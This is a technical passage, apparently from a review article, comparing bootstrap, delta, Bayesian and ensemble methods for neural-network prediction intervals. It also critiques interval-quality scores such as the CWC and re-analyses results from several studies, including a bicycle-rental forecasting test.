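Tibshirani compared two bootstraps, pairs sampling and residual sampling, with the delta method and the sandwich estimator on several examples. Each method estimated the standard error of a forecast from an ordinary layered network. The two bootstraps performed best, which Tibshirani attributed partly to the bootstrap networks having different starting weights as well as different data.

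In the running example, with $V_{\text{data}}=3$ and $V_{\text{train}}=1$, a single network's forecast has a standard error of $\sqrt{3+1}=2$. A delta method that estimates the sampling variance perfectly but leaves out $V_{\text{train}}$ gives $\sqrt3=1.73$, which is 13% too low. With $V_{\text{data}}=1$ and $V_{\text{train}}=3$, the correct standard error is still 2, but the delta method gives 1.

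This advantage may not hold for a bagged forecast, because bagging averages out most of the training randomness. With 50 members and the original variances of 3 and 1, the forecast's standard error is $\sqrt{3.08}=1.75$, so the delta method's 1.73 is closer than the bootstrap's 2. Tibshirani's result therefore favours the bootstrap most clearly when the forecast comes from a single network.

The delta method may also have done worse because of its noise estimate. According to Dybowski and Roberts, Tibshirani estimated the noise variance as the average squared error on the training data. In a linear model with 36 coefficients and 120 cases, this average would be 70% of the true noise variance. A better noise estimate could have narrowed the gap without any change to the linear approximation.

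Tibshirani found that pairs sampling was slightly more robust than residual sampling for overfitted networks, as Barry-Straume, Son and colleagues (2026) mention in *Benchmarking Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification Methodologies for Predicting Turbine Gas Temperature Degradation*. This may be because residual sampling relies on training errors.

Tibshirani compared methods by their standard errors, not by their prediction intervals for time series. Differences in the standard error have less effect on a prediction interval because its width also depends on the noise variance. If the noise variance is 9, estimating the squared standard error as 3 instead of 4 narrows the interval by only 4%. A method can therefore be clearly worse at estimating standard errors and still produce nearly the same prediction intervals.

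### Prediction intervals from small data sets

Heskes did test prediction intervals, in the simulation described earlier. Against a target of 68%, the bootstrap intervals had 65% coverage, and those from the simpler method, which resembled a mean-variance network, had 58%. If the errors were normally distributed, the bootstrap intervals were about 6% too narrow and the simpler method's intervals about 19% too narrow.

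The simpler method estimated the noise from training errors, which were probably a poor guide in this experiment because each network had 25 weights and the data set had only 50 points, of which a resample contains about 32 distinct ones. The method also ignored the spread of the networks' predictions, so the coverage figures alone cannot show how much each difference contributed. The spread had a visible effect near the middle of the input range, where training points were scarce and the networks disagreed.

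In *Confidence Estimation Methods for Neural Networks* (2000), Papadopoulos, Edwards and Murray compared the bootstrap with mean-variance networks and a Bayesian approximation. They simulated outcomes that depended on five inputs, with a noise standard deviation between about 0.05 and 2. They used three training sets of 120 cases each, with about twice the usual density of cases where the noise was low in the first set, high in the second and average in the third. They tested the intervals, at a nominal level of 95%, on 10,000 cases.

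For each method, the researchers trained 100 networks and drew 100 random committees of 20 from them. The variance estimates for the methods other than the bootstrap included the disagreement between networks in a committee, so all the methods could capture variation from starting weights. This removed the advantage that Tibshirani had credited to the bootstrap.

The best method depended on which region had extra data. The bootstrap and one version of the Bayesian method appeared to do better on the sets with extra data in the low-noise and average-noise regions. Mean-variance networks and the Bayesian method did best on the set with extra data in the high-noise region. This makes sense because a network can fit a few noisy cases closely and then underestimate the noise around them, a problem that more data in the noisy region reduces.

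The bootstrap's coverage was above 95% on every data set. Papadopoulos and colleagues thought a larger committee would probably help, but this seems doubtful because adding members doesn't reduce the average spread. The excess coverage is more consistent with the mismatch described earlier between the variance of one network and a forecast that averages 20 networks.

They removed repeated cases from each resample, an unusual step that complicates this explanation. This left about 76 distinct cases out of 120. For a simple average, the variance between such reduced samples is only 58% of the correct value, so this step alone would make the intervals too narrow. But each network had 36 weights for the mean, which are harder to fit to 76 cases than to 120, and this may have increased the disagreement between networks. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

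The researchers also used real data from a paper mill to predict how much a sheet would curl, which the mill can measure only after manufacture. There were 369 training cases with eight inputs each, and 185 test cases. Mean-variance networks and the Bayesian method had the best coverage, but the bootstrap had more accurate forecasts, with a test error averaging 2.5% lower than that of the mean-variance networks. With only 185 independent test cases, the measured coverage of a perfect 95% interval typically varies by 1.6 percentage points, so small differences in coverage are weak evidence that one method is better.

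Papadopoulos and colleagues suggested that the bootstrap might still be the best choice for the mill, which has to retrain its networks regularly as conditions change, because the Bayesian method took much longer to train. The bootstrap's better forecasts and faster training may outweigh its slightly wide intervals.

### Twelve case studies with no overall winner

Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues (2011) made the largest of these comparisons in *Comprehensive Review of Neural Network-Based Prediction Intervals and New Advances*. They tested the delta method, the Bayesian approximation, the bootstrap and mean-variance networks on 12 synthetic and real problems. The delta and Bayesian methods did best on interval quality, which combines coverage and width, and on repeatability, the similarity of results across repeated runs. The bootstrap and mean-variance networks needed the least computation,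 and their interval widths responded best to the uncertainty in the data.

The delta method's good performance doesn't necessarily contradict Tibshirani's result. As the previous calculation showed, a 13% error in the standard error may change a prediction interval by only 4%. So a bootstrap interval that is slightly too wide can rank below a delta interval, even if the delta method leaves out some of the training randomness.

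The ranking by computational demand is more surprising, since the bootstrap trains so many networks. Computing the Hessian probably explains part of it, and Papadopoulos and colleagues also found Bayesian training slow. But Nourani, Jabbarian Paknezhad and Tanaka (2021), in *Prediction Interval Estimation Methods for Artificial Neural Network (ANN)-Based Modeling*, name computational demand on large data sets as the bootstrap's main disadvantage. They also note that once the Hessian is available, a Bayesian interval for a new input requires only the gradient. Which method needs the least computation therefore depends on the number of weights, the amount of data, and whether the forecaster cares more about training time or forecasting time.

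Smaller studies are also inconclusive. Nourani and colleagues describe a flood-forecasting study by Kasiviswanathan and Sudheer in which Bayesian intervals were narrower than bootstrap intervals, but width alone doesn't show that the Bayesian method was better. According to Barry-Straume and colleagues, Zio compared the bootstrap with the delta method on a simulated sine wave and found that the bootstrap's forecasts had more bias but less variance and a smaller overall error.

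Khosravi and colleagues also combined the intervals from the individual methods. They adjusted the combination with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies and selects candidate solutions, to minimize a loss based on coverage and width. The combined intervals had much better quality than those of any single method. This is plausible, because one method's narrow intervals can offset another's overly wide ones. But the result depends on their measure of quality, which has a serious flaw.

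### A score that rewards the wrong intervals

Khosravi and colleagues judged intervals by the coverage width-based criterion, or CWC. Let $C$ be the coverage, $W$ the mean width, $R$ the range of the outcomes, and $\mu$ the nominal level. Then

$$\text{CWC}=\frac{W}{R}\Big(1+\mathbf{1}[C<\mu]\,e^{\eta(\mu-C)}\Big)$$

and lower scores are better. If coverage reaches the nominal level, the score is just the normalized width. If it falls short, the score rises exponentially. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, report that Khosravi and colleagues proposed $\eta=50$.

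With this setting and a nominal level of 90%, coverage of 89% multiplies the width by 2.6, coverage of 85% by 13, and coverage of 80% by 149. The score is therefore very sensitive to chance. On 100 independent outcomes, intervals with a true coverage of exactly 90% cover fewer than 90 outcomes about 42% of the time. If they happen to cover 87, the score is 5.5 times as high as if they had covered 90.

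The more basic defect is that the penalty multiplies the width. An interval of zero width therefore scores zero, the best possible value, even if it never contains the outcome and so has a penalty factor of about $3.5\times10^{19}$. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019) adds a small constant to the width to prevent this.

Adding a constant doesn't fix a subtler problem, which is that uninformative intervals can get a better CWC than correct ones. Pinson and Tastu (2014) demonstrated this in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”* with outcomes between 0 and 1 that are usually close to one end or the other. The correct central 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983 and has a CWC of 0.966, taking $R=1$. A forecaster could instead report the whole range from 0 to 1 on a random 90% of occasions and the single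 point 0.5 on the rest. These intervals also have 90% coverage, but their mean width is only 0.9, so their CWC improves to 0.9 even though they contain no information about the outcomes.

If a score uses only overall coverage and mean width, and prefers narrower intervals at equal coverage, a method that optimizes it can improve the score by making some intervals too wide and others far too narrow. The gain from combining intervals may therefore be smaller than the scores suggest. The same concern applies to *Constructing optimal prediction intervals by using neural networks and bootstrap method* (Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2015), which trains the bootstrap's noise network with a cost function based on coverage and width. Barry-Straume and colleagues give the improvement in interval quality as 28%.

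Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) responded in *Closure to the Discussion of “Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts”*. They analysed how the criterion had affected their published intervals and discussed other ways to construct and evaluate intervals.

### The interval score

Pinson and Tastu recommend scores based on a 1972 proposal by Winkler. The usual version, the interval score, adds a penalty for each miss in proportion to its distance from the interval. For a nominal level of $1-\alpha$,

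$$\text{IS}=(U-L)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(L-y,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-U,0)$$

Lower scores are again better. For a 90% interval, $\alpha=0.1$ and the penalty factor is 20. If the interval runs from 94 to 106 rentals and the outcome is 103, the score is the width, 12. If the outcome is 110, the score is $12+20\times4=92$.

To see why the factor is $2/\alpha$, suppose the forecaster raises the upper limit by a small amount $\delta$. The width always increases by $\delta$, while the penalty falls by $2\delta/\alpha$ whenever the outcome is above the limit. The change improves the average score if

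$$\frac{2}{\alpha}P(y>U)>1$$

The best upper limit therefore leaves a probability of $\alpha/2$ above it, and by the same argument the best lower limit leaves $\alpha/2$ below it. The score is called proper because a forecaster cannot improve its expected value by reporting anything other than the true central interval.

In the running example, the forecast errors have a variance of 13. The correct 90% interval has an average interval score of 14.9. The interval that counts the spread twice is too wide and scores 16.0, while the interval from the spread alone is too narrow and scores 20.7. In Pinson and Tastu's example, the correct interval scores 0.98 and the random interval scores 1.65, which reverses the CWC ranking.

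The interval score depends on the units and on how hard the outcomes are to predict, so it can compare methods only on the same data. It also doesn't show whether a poor score comes from excess width or from misses, so researchers should report coverage as well. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) prefers it to the CWC but modifies it to penalize low coverage more heavily, because a missed outcome is often more harmful than a slightly wide interval.

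Although some researchers reject the CWC, Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 measures on 26 data sets and found it to be one of the two most dependable. Their benchmark tests how consistently the measures rank forecasts. It doesn't test whether a forecaster can exploit a measure, which matters most when a method optimizes that measure directly.

The other measure they recommend, the expected normalized calibration error, is useful for judging the spread. It groups forecasts by predicted standard deviation and compares that prediction with each group's actual root mean squared error. If the predicted standard deviation is 4 and the actual error is 5, the discrepancy is 25%. This tests whether larger predicted uncertainty goes with larger errors, which overall coverage can't measure.

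### The turbine temperature study

Barry-Straume and colleagues compared five interval methods on gas temperatures inside aircraft engines, aiming for 95% coverage. They trained and validated the networks on data from 122 engines and tested them on data from six others. Each network had three hidden layers and predicted the temperature from measurements such as shaft speeds and pressures.

The methods' names can mislead. The "bootstrap" consisted of ten networks trained on the same data without resampling, but with different starting weights and a different order of cases. The "delta" method used one network and a constant error variance, without the gradient or Hessian. The "Bayesian" method was Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps dropout on during forecasting and measures the spread of 50 outputs for the same input.

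The table gives the overall results. The study didn't report the interval score, so the last column is a rough estimate of it from the reported widths and errors. The estimate assumes that the errors follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero and that each method's intervals all have the same width.

| Name in the study | Coverage (%) | Mean width (°C) | Mean absolute error (°C) | CWC, without dividing by the range | Approximate interval score |
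|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 96 | 70.6 | 9.1 | 70.6 | 71 |
| Bootstrap | 35 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 7.8 × 10¹³ | 132 |
| Delta | 94 | 32.2 | 6.7 | 86.9 | 40 |
| Direct bound estimation | 98 | 39.7 | 7.6 | 39.7 | 44 |
| Mean-variance network | 96 | 37.1 | 6.5 | 37.1 | 41 |

Barry-Straume and colleagues concluded that the mean-variance network offered the best balance. Their "bootstrap" had the most accurate forecasts but by far the worst coverage. The procedure they describe adds a noise variance to the disagreement between networks, but they appear to have left the noise out of the reported intervals. A 95% interval 6.8 °C wide implies a standard deviation of 1.7 °C, while the root mean squared error was about 7.4 °C. If the errors were normally distributed, such an interval would contain 35% of outcomes, which matches the coverage they report.

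On a rough estimate, including the noise would probably move the ensemble from last place to first. The "delta" intervals imply an error standard deviation of 8.2 °C. Combining this with the ensemble's 1.7 °C gives intervals about 33 °C wide, with roughly 97% coverage and an interval score of about 36. The winning mean-variance method, as described, also included disagreement among five networks, so it was closer to a complete ensemble method than its name suggests.

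The CWC also exaggerates the difference between the "delta" method and the mean-variance network. Their approximate interval scores are almost equal, but the "delta" method's coverage was one percentage point below the target, which more than doubled its CWC to 86.9. The mean-variance network's CWC was 37.1.

Direct bound estimation had a different handicap because its training loss corresponded to a coverage of about 97.3% instead of 95%. The loss was the mean width plus 75 times the average distance by which outcomes fell outside the limits, which is the interval score with $2/\alpha=75$. The actual coverage was 98%. If the errors were normally distributed, its 95% intervals would have been about 35 °C wide, narrower than those of the mean-variance network.

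The reported results also contain inconsistencies. The mean width of the dropout intervals is 70.6 °C overall, but 19.3 °C during takeoff, 63.5 °C during climb and 46.8 °C during cruise. The overall mean can't be larger than all three phase means if these phases make up the whole test set. The "bootstrap" figures for coverage, width and error are the same overall as during climb, which suggests a copying error or different test data. Any such errors carry over to the rough interval scores.

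The study didn't test any bootstrap method, so it doesn't change the ranking of those methods. It does show how badly intervals can perform when their width comes only from disagreement between networks. Even without the inconsistencies, six test engines would be too few to separate the three methods with approximate scores between 40 and 44, because many measurements from the same engine are likely to share errors.

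## Experiments separating resampled data from random starting weights

Tibshirani credited part of the bootstrap's success to the ensemble members' different starting weights. If these weights, rather than the resamples, cause most of the disagreement between members, a forecaster could train every member on the full data. Experiments on this question reach opposite conclusions, partly because they measure different things.

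### Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange

In *Evaluating Neural Network Predictors by Bootstrapping* (1994), LeBaron and Weigend forecast daily trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange between December 1962 and September 1987. They had about 6,200 sequences, each with 12 inputs describing the previous three days' volume, price changes and volatility. For each split of the data, they drew 1,500 test cases with replacement, set aside another 1,500 cases to decide when to stop training, and trained a network on the remaining 3,400 or so. These training sets contained no repeated cases, unlike bootstrap resamples.

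LeBaron and Weigend trained 2,523 networks, each on a new split of the data, and another 697 on one fixed split. In both groups, the starting weights, learning rate and number of hidden units (two to six) varied at random. Each network's score was the share of the variance in outcomes that its forecasts failed to explain, usually about 0.5. Scores varied far more across splits than across networks on the same split, so they saw little hope of improving the forecasts by fine-tuning the networks.

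However, each new split changed the test set as well as the training set, and the test set can change a score even if the forecasting rule stays the same. With 1,500 test cases and bell-shaped data, the score of a single fixed forecasting rule would have a standard deviation of about 0.018. LeBaron and Weigend's comparison with a linear model implies a standard deviation of about 0.022 across splits. On this rough estimate, the changing test set accounts for two-thirds of the variance they attributed to the sample.

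The linear model has no starting weights, yet its scores across the 2,523 splits had a correlation of 0.936 with the networks' scores and so account for about 88% of their variance. Most of the variation in the networks' scores therefore came from how hard each split was for any model. To measure the spread of the forecasts, the experiment would have needed to use the same test set for all the networks.

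LeBaron and Weigend compared the networks' forecasts for the same period, the weeks before the stock market crash of October 1987. On many days, the forecasts were close together but too high or too low. Noise alone would produce many such misses, since the forecasts explained only half the variance. The forecasts spread apart as the crash approached, but LeBaron and Weigend didn't separate the effect of the training data from the effect of the network settings.

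### Ensembles trained on the full data

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) dropped the resampling. Each network in their deep ensemble trains on all the data but has its own starting weights and sees the cases in a different order. The members are mean-variance networks, and the ensemble's predictive variance is the average of their noise variances plus the variance of their means. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend using five networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

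Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also found that bagging made performance worse, though they don't give figures in the main text. They note that Lee and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about forecast accuracy in *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015). They explain that each bagged network misses about 37% of the distinct cases. Resampling is useful when training always reaches the same solution, because without it all the members would be identical. Networks already reach different solutions from different starting weights, so they may lose data and gain little from resampling.

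Lost data can't fully explain why bootstrapping doesn't improve on simpler ensembles. In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) adjusted for the share of unique cases in each resample and still found no benefit from bootstrapping.

Bagging may also look worse when ensembles are small, even if the resamples lose no information, because resampling adds variation to each member and averaging only a few members leaves more of it in the forecast. In the running example, with a sampling variance of 3 and a training variance of 1, the average of five full-data networks has an error variance of $3+1/5=3.2$, compared with $3+4/5=3.8$ for five resampled networks. With 50 members, the two figures are 3.02 and 3.08, so the disadvantage nearly disappears.

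A less accurate forecast can still have a better estimate of uncertainty. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) analyses a linear model with noisy data and shows that a suitably bootstrapped ensemble can reproduce the exact Bayesian distribution of the coefficients. Without bootstrapping, the ensembles it studies differ from that distribution by at least an amount that depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. A comparison on one kind of data may therefore be a poor guide to results on data with a different amount of noise.

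Benevedes and Thaler (2025), in *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with w_i f_i Ensembles*, provide more recent evidence on how much data each ensemble member needs. They estimated the ratio of two probability densities by combining small networks with fitted weights instead of a plain average. One protocol trained each network on a bootstrap resample, and the other trained each on a separate part of the training data. On a simple problem with one input, the two protocols' coverage differed by at most five percentage points.

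Benevedes and Thaler then estimated the proportion of two kinds of particle jet in a mixed sample, and the bootstrap had clearly better coverage than partitioning the data. With 32 networks and 20,000 training jets, each network in the partition had only 625 jets, while a resample contained about 12,600 distinct ones. Benevedes and Thaler suggest that the networks in the partition were too poorly trained. They did not test networks that all trained on the full data, and their intervals came from uncertainty in the fitted weights instead of disagreement between networks. The experiment shows that very small training sets can harm coverage, but not that resampling is better than training every network on the full data.

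### How much of the spread comes from each source

Jain and Bates measured the two sources of variation directly in large image and text classifiers. For three of their four tasks, they drew 25 reweighted versions of the training data and trained 25 networks on each, using different random seeds to set the starting weights and the order of the cases. They trained 25 more on the original data, for a total of 650 networks per task. For ImageNet, the fourth task, they used ten instead of 25 at each step.

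They split the disagreement into a part between data versions and a part between seeds. The data part was 11% as large as the seed part for a set of small photographs, 30% for ImageNet, 37% for news articles and 66% for 900 images of skin lesions. With ordinary bootstrap resamples, the figures were 24% for the small photographs, 47% for the news articles and 61% for the skin lesions.

The data's true share is probably even smaller, because an average over 25 seeds still contains a twenty-fifth of the seed variation, which the calculation attributes to the data. If their measure behaves like a variance, as their large-sample formula suggests, the 11% should be about 7%. For ImageNet, with only ten seeds, the 30% should be about 20%.

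Jain and Bates suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data would, but averaging reduces only the seed part. If the true ratio of the data part to the seed part is 20%, averaging ten networks cuts the seed part to half the size of the data part, and adding more networks would help little.

The balance between the effects of data and training is different in smaller networks that forecast numbers. Sluijterman and colleagues used networks with hidden layers of 40, 30 and 20 units and simulated data based on real data sets. They trained one group of 50 networks on the same outcomes and another group on new outcomes for each network. The variance in the first group measured the effect of training, and the extra variance in the second measured the effect of the data. In a simulation based on protein structure, the data effect was larger than the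 training effect with fewer than 5,000 cases, and it was still substantial with many more. It shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases, which is slower than the usual theory predicts.

These networks resemble Petneházi's much more than a large image classifier does. At about 12,000 training sequences, the protein result suggests that training randomness would be the larger part of the spread, but sampling variation would still matter. This is only a rough guide because neighbouring bicycle sequences overlap. Sluijterman and colleagues also kept the inputs fixed, which leaves out the variation from drawing different inputs.

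Network size may also partly explain the stock exchange results. Those networks had at most 85 weights and captured almost nothing that a linear model did not. With so little nonlinear structure to learn, different starting weights probably led to similar forecasts.

### Do full-data ensembles give intervals that are too narrow?

Defenders of bagging usually argue that full-data ensembles forecast better but leave sampling variation out of their intervals. In the running example, the forecasts of 50 full-data members have a variance of 1, while their average has an error variance of 3.02. A nominal 90% confidence interval based on the members' variance therefore contains the true mean only about 66% of the time.

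If the sampling variance is 1 and the training variance is 3, the result reverses. The spread is 3, the average has an error variance of only 1.06, and coverage exceeds 99%. The interval omits sampling variation but includes training randomness that averaging has mostly removed. These errors cancel when the two variances are about equal. With five members, they cancel when the sampling variance is 80% of the training variance.

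The table shows this calculation for four simulations by Sluijterman and colleagues. Coverage error is the typical distance, in percentage points, between the coverage of confidence intervals at individual inputs and the nominal 80%. The last column is for their own method, which adds an estimate of sampling variation to the same five networks.

| Simulation based on | Sampling variance ÷ training variance | Error variance of a five-network average | Spread of full-data networks | Coverage error, full-data ensemble | Coverage error, sampling variation added |
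|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.61 | 1.22 | 1.52 | 33 | 28 |
| Concrete strength | 1.02 | 7.87 | 6.45 | 29 | 16 |
| Building energy use | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 26 | 20 |
| Robot arm | 0.59 | 0.0013 | 0.0017 | 8 | 9 |

Adding sampling variation helped most for concrete, where it made up the largest share of the variance, and didn't help for the robot arm, where it made up the smallest. This supports the objection to full-data ensembles, but also shows that omitting sampling variation isn't always harmful. The remaining errors are large, and bias explains some of them. Sluijterman and colleagues found inputs where the networks shared a large error that neither method detects.

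The effect on prediction intervals was smaller. For the concrete data, adding sampling variation reduced the coverage error from about 12 percentage points to 9 and widened the intervals by 8%. The effect is also smaller in the running example. With a sampling variance of 3, a training variance of 1 and a known noise variance of 9, a full-data ensemble's 90% prediction interval contains about 87% of outcomes.

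Sluijterman and colleagues also tested the ordinary bootstrap, and its confidence intervals had the worst coverage on six of the eight data sets. Some of these results are hard to explain. For the robot arm, judging by the score, 80% intervals contained the true mean only about 1% of the time, although they were nearly as wide as those of the full-data ensemble, which did well. The bootstrap's less accurate forecasts are unlikely to explain this on their own. There may have been a large bias at almost every input or a mistake in the calculation, so this comparison is weak evidence against bootstrapping.

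Calvo-Pardo, Mancini and Olmo (2021), in *Ensemble Predictors for Deep Neural Networks*, compared prediction intervals from the bootstrap with those from networks that all trained on the full data but had different starting weights and different randomly chosen structures. They found little difference. In simulations, both methods had about the right coverage at nominal levels of 95% and 99%, and the full-data networks did better at 90%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting weights, because the different structures add variation between networks that an ordinary deep ensemble lacks.

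*Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* compared ensembles of 15 networks on six collections of time series, with three types of network for each collection. The bootstrap members trained on blocks of 30 consecutive steps, and each resample was half the size of the training set. This puts the bootstrap at a disadvantage, because a half-sized resample contains about 39% of the distinct sequences, compared with 63% for a full-sized one.

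In one version of the test, each interval's width was proportional to the members' standard deviation, with the scaling factor set from recent errors. The factor corrects the overall size of the spread, so the comparison mainly tests whether the spread is larger where the errors are larger. Full-data ensembles did better on a version of the interval score in 11 of the 18 combinations, and bootstrap ensembles did better in the other seven.

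Full-data ensembles had their clearest advantage on monthly financial series with only 728 values, where their scores were 19% to 32% lower. The two methods were nearly equal on solar power series with 4,380 values, and the bootstrap did better with two of the three network types on wind power series with 8,784. Losing data may matter less when there is more of it, which would explain this pattern, but the other three collections don't clearly follow it. The scores also depend on the accuracy of the forecasts, so they don't measure the quality of the spread alone.

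### A crossed design

To separate the effects of resampling and starting weights for one forecasting problem, the forecaster can draw $R$ resamples and $S$ sets of starting weights and train a network for every combination. All the networks forecast the same later period, which avoids the problem in LeBaron and Weigend's experiment. For a time series, the resamples should consist of blocks of consecutive observations.

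For a given input, let $\hat y_{rs}$ be the forecast from resample $r$ and starting weights $s$. We can write it as

$$\hat y_{rs}=\mu+a_r+b_s+c_{rs}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $a_r$ the effect of the resample, $b_s$ the effect of the starting weights and $c_{rs}$ the effect of the particular combination. The last term matters because the same starting weights may lead to a good solution on one resample and a poor one on another. Let $V_a$, $V_b$ and $V_c$ be the variances of these effects. A dot in the table marks an index that has been averaged over.

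| Source of variation | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resamples | $R-1$ | $\frac{S}{R-1}\sum_r(\bar y_{r\cdot}-\bar y_{\cdot\cdot})^2$ | $S\,V_a+V_c$ |
| Starting weights | $S-1$ | $\frac{R}{S-1}\sum_s(\bar y_{\cdot s}-\bar y_{\cdot\cdot})^2$ | $R\,V_b+V_c$ |
| Combination | $(R-1)(S-1)$ | $\frac{1}{(R-1)(S-1)}\sum_{r,s}(\hat y_{rs}-\bar y_{r\cdot}-\bar y_{\cdot s}+\bar y_{\cdot\cdot})^2$ | $V_c$ |

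Subtracting the last mean square from the first and dividing by $S$ estimates $V_a$, the bootstrap's estimate of sampling variance. The training variance is $V_b+V_c$, because it includes every difference between networks trained on the same data. With ten resamples and ten sets of starting weights, mean squares of 30.8, 2.8 and 0.8 would give $V_a=3$, $V_b=0.2$ and $V_c=0.8$, which matches the running example.

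Ten resamples give only a rough estimate. If the effects are normally distributed, the estimate of 3 would have a standard error of about 1.5 at a single input. A forecaster who doesn't need to separate $V_b$ from $V_c$ can make better use of 100 networks by drawing 50 resamples and training two networks on each, always from new starting weights. The standard error of the estimated sampling variance then falls to about 0.7, and the estimated training variance of 1 has a standard error of 0.2.

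The forecaster should also train a group of networks on the full data. If the variance between them is close to the variance between networks trained on the same resample, resampling has not changed the training randomness much. Jain and Bates found that the full-data variance was 84% to 98% of the same-resample variance, or 77% to 84% with ordinary bootstrap resamples. Comparing the errors of a full-data ensemble and a bagged ensemble of the same size on the later period would show how much resampling reduces accuracy.

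## Tests on real time series

The strictest test of a prediction interval uses outcomes from after the training period. Petneházi tested the whole procedure this way.

### Two years of bicycle rentals

Petneházi kept the last 30% of the hourly rentals, about 5,200 hours or seven months, for testing. He compared the LSTM with the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler recurrent network with fewer weights, using the settings described earlier and a nominal level of 90%. He didn't tune the settings, so the test results don't come from picking the best of many attempts.

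The LSTM receives about 23 numbers for each hour in a 16-hour sequence. They include the rentals one, two, three, 24, 48 and 168 hours earlier, the hour of the day, the day of the week, and markers for holidays and working hours. With these inputs, the LSTM has about 7,200 weights, or 0.6 per training sequence. The earlier figure of 0.37 was based on a single input per hour.

The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE) and the interval results. Petneházi doesn't state how many hours ahead the multi-step forecasts go.

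| Network | Data | RMSE, average member | RMSE, bagged | Coverage (%) | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Left-out, one step | 33.2 | 31.4 | 96 | 100 |
| LSTM | Test, one step | 49.5 | 45.7 | 94 | 143 |
| LSTM | Test, multi-step | 103.3 | 90.6 | 94 | 372 |
| GRU | Left-out, one step | 33.9 | 32.0 | 96 | 108 |
| GRU | Test, one step | 52.0 | 48.1 | 96 | 161 |
| GRU | Test, multi-step | 105.4 | 93.9 | 95 | 408 |

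### Did bagging help?

Petneházi concluded that recurrent networks can benefit from bagging. The bagged LSTM's RMSE was 8% lower than its average member's for one-step forecasts and 12% lower for multi-step forecasts. However, the averaging identity guarantees that the bagged forecast's mean squared error is never higher than its members' average, so only the size of the gain is informative. Bagging also raised the LSTM's accuracy from 85% to 87% in predicting whether rentals would rise or fall, an improvement the identity doesn't guarantee.

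The tests did not include networks trained on all the data. Each member was trained on only about 63% of the distinct sequences, so a single network trained on all of them might have done better than a typical member. If its RMSE had been more than 8% lower than a typical member's, it would also have beaten the bagged forecast. The loss from resampling may be small here, because most of the values in an omitted sequence also appear in neighbouring sequences.

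Averaging can also help without resampling. *Predicting Inflation with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) forecasts US inflation 24 months ahead with 1,400 networks that have different starting values. Their average was more accurate than the individual networks because it reduced the variation due to starting values. Petneházi's gain might therefore have come from averaging 50 networks rather than from resampling. A comparison with 50 averaged networks, all trained on the full data, would show whether resampling helped.

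### Why the errors grew after the training period

The bagged LSTM's RMSE was 31.4 on left-out sequences and 45.7 in the test period, an increase of 46%. Overlapping sequences could explain this, because they can make left-out errors too small. The overlap here is longer than 16 hours, since the inputs include rentals from a week earlier. The other likely explanation is that the rentals themselves changed.

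Petneházi's figures for $R^2$, the share of the variance that the forecasts explain, help to separate these explanations. The standard deviation of the rentals is

$$\text{SD}=\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{1-R^2}}$$

This gives about 160 rentals an hour for the left-out sequences and 220 for the test period. Rentals therefore varied about 38% more in the test period, which would explain most of the increase in error if errors grew in proportion. Because Petneházi rounded $R^2$ to two decimals, the increase in variability could be between 30% and 48%, which leaves at most about 12% for overlap and all other causes. His measure of percentage error was slightly lower in the test period, at 22.8 compared with 25.8.

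These figures don't rule out an overlap effect, which could be hidden if the test months were easier to forecast relative to their volume. To measure overlap separately, a forecaster could leave whole weeks out of the training period, with a gap of about eight days on each side. They could also compute every error from a network trained only on earlier data. *Modeling freshwater inflow to a tropical estuary using stochastic and neural-network approaches* does this for monthly river flow in Brazil, so later observations can't influence the errors that set the interval's width.

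### How much of the width comes from disagreement?

Petneházi doesn't report the spread, but the averaging identity gives a rough value. The difference between the members' and the bagged forecast's squared errors is the spread with divisor 50, and the interval's mean width gives the total variance. For the LSTM one step ahead,

$$S^2\approx\frac{50}{49}\big(49.53^2-45.74^2\big)\approx 370,\qquad s^2\approx\left(\frac{143.09}{2\times1.68}\right)^2\approx 1{,}810$$

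The spread therefore makes up about a fifth of the variance behind the interval. For the GRU, the same calculation gives about a sixth.

This result is approximate. The members' figure of 49.53 is an average of their scores, so squaring it slightly understates their mean squared error. Squaring the mean width also understates the average variance. If the widths' standard deviation were half their mean, the average variance would be 25% higher and the spread's share would be 16%. The factor of 1.68 is an assumption, because Petneházi doesn't give the degrees of freedom.

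The same calculation for the left-out sequences gives a spread of about 130 and a noise variance of about 760. In the test period, these rose to about 370 and 1,440. Members disagreed more when their errors were larger, as they should, but about three-quarters of the increase in variance came from the noise network. Its inputs include recent rentals, so it could predict larger errors when more bicycles were being rented.

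Widening the intervals helped. If the LSTM intervals in the test period had all been 30% narrower, which would have kept their mean width at 100, they would have contained only about 81% of outcomes. This estimate assumes that errors at each hour follow a bell curve and that interval widths are proportional to the errors' standard deviations. For a bell curve, the mean absolute error is 0.798 standard deviations, so the reported value of 30.2 implies an average standard deviation of 37.9.

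Under the same assumptions, intervals based on the noise estimate alone would have contained about 91% of outcomes, and intervals based on the spread alone about 60%. Petneházi's coverage therefore mostly tests the noise network rather than the spread.

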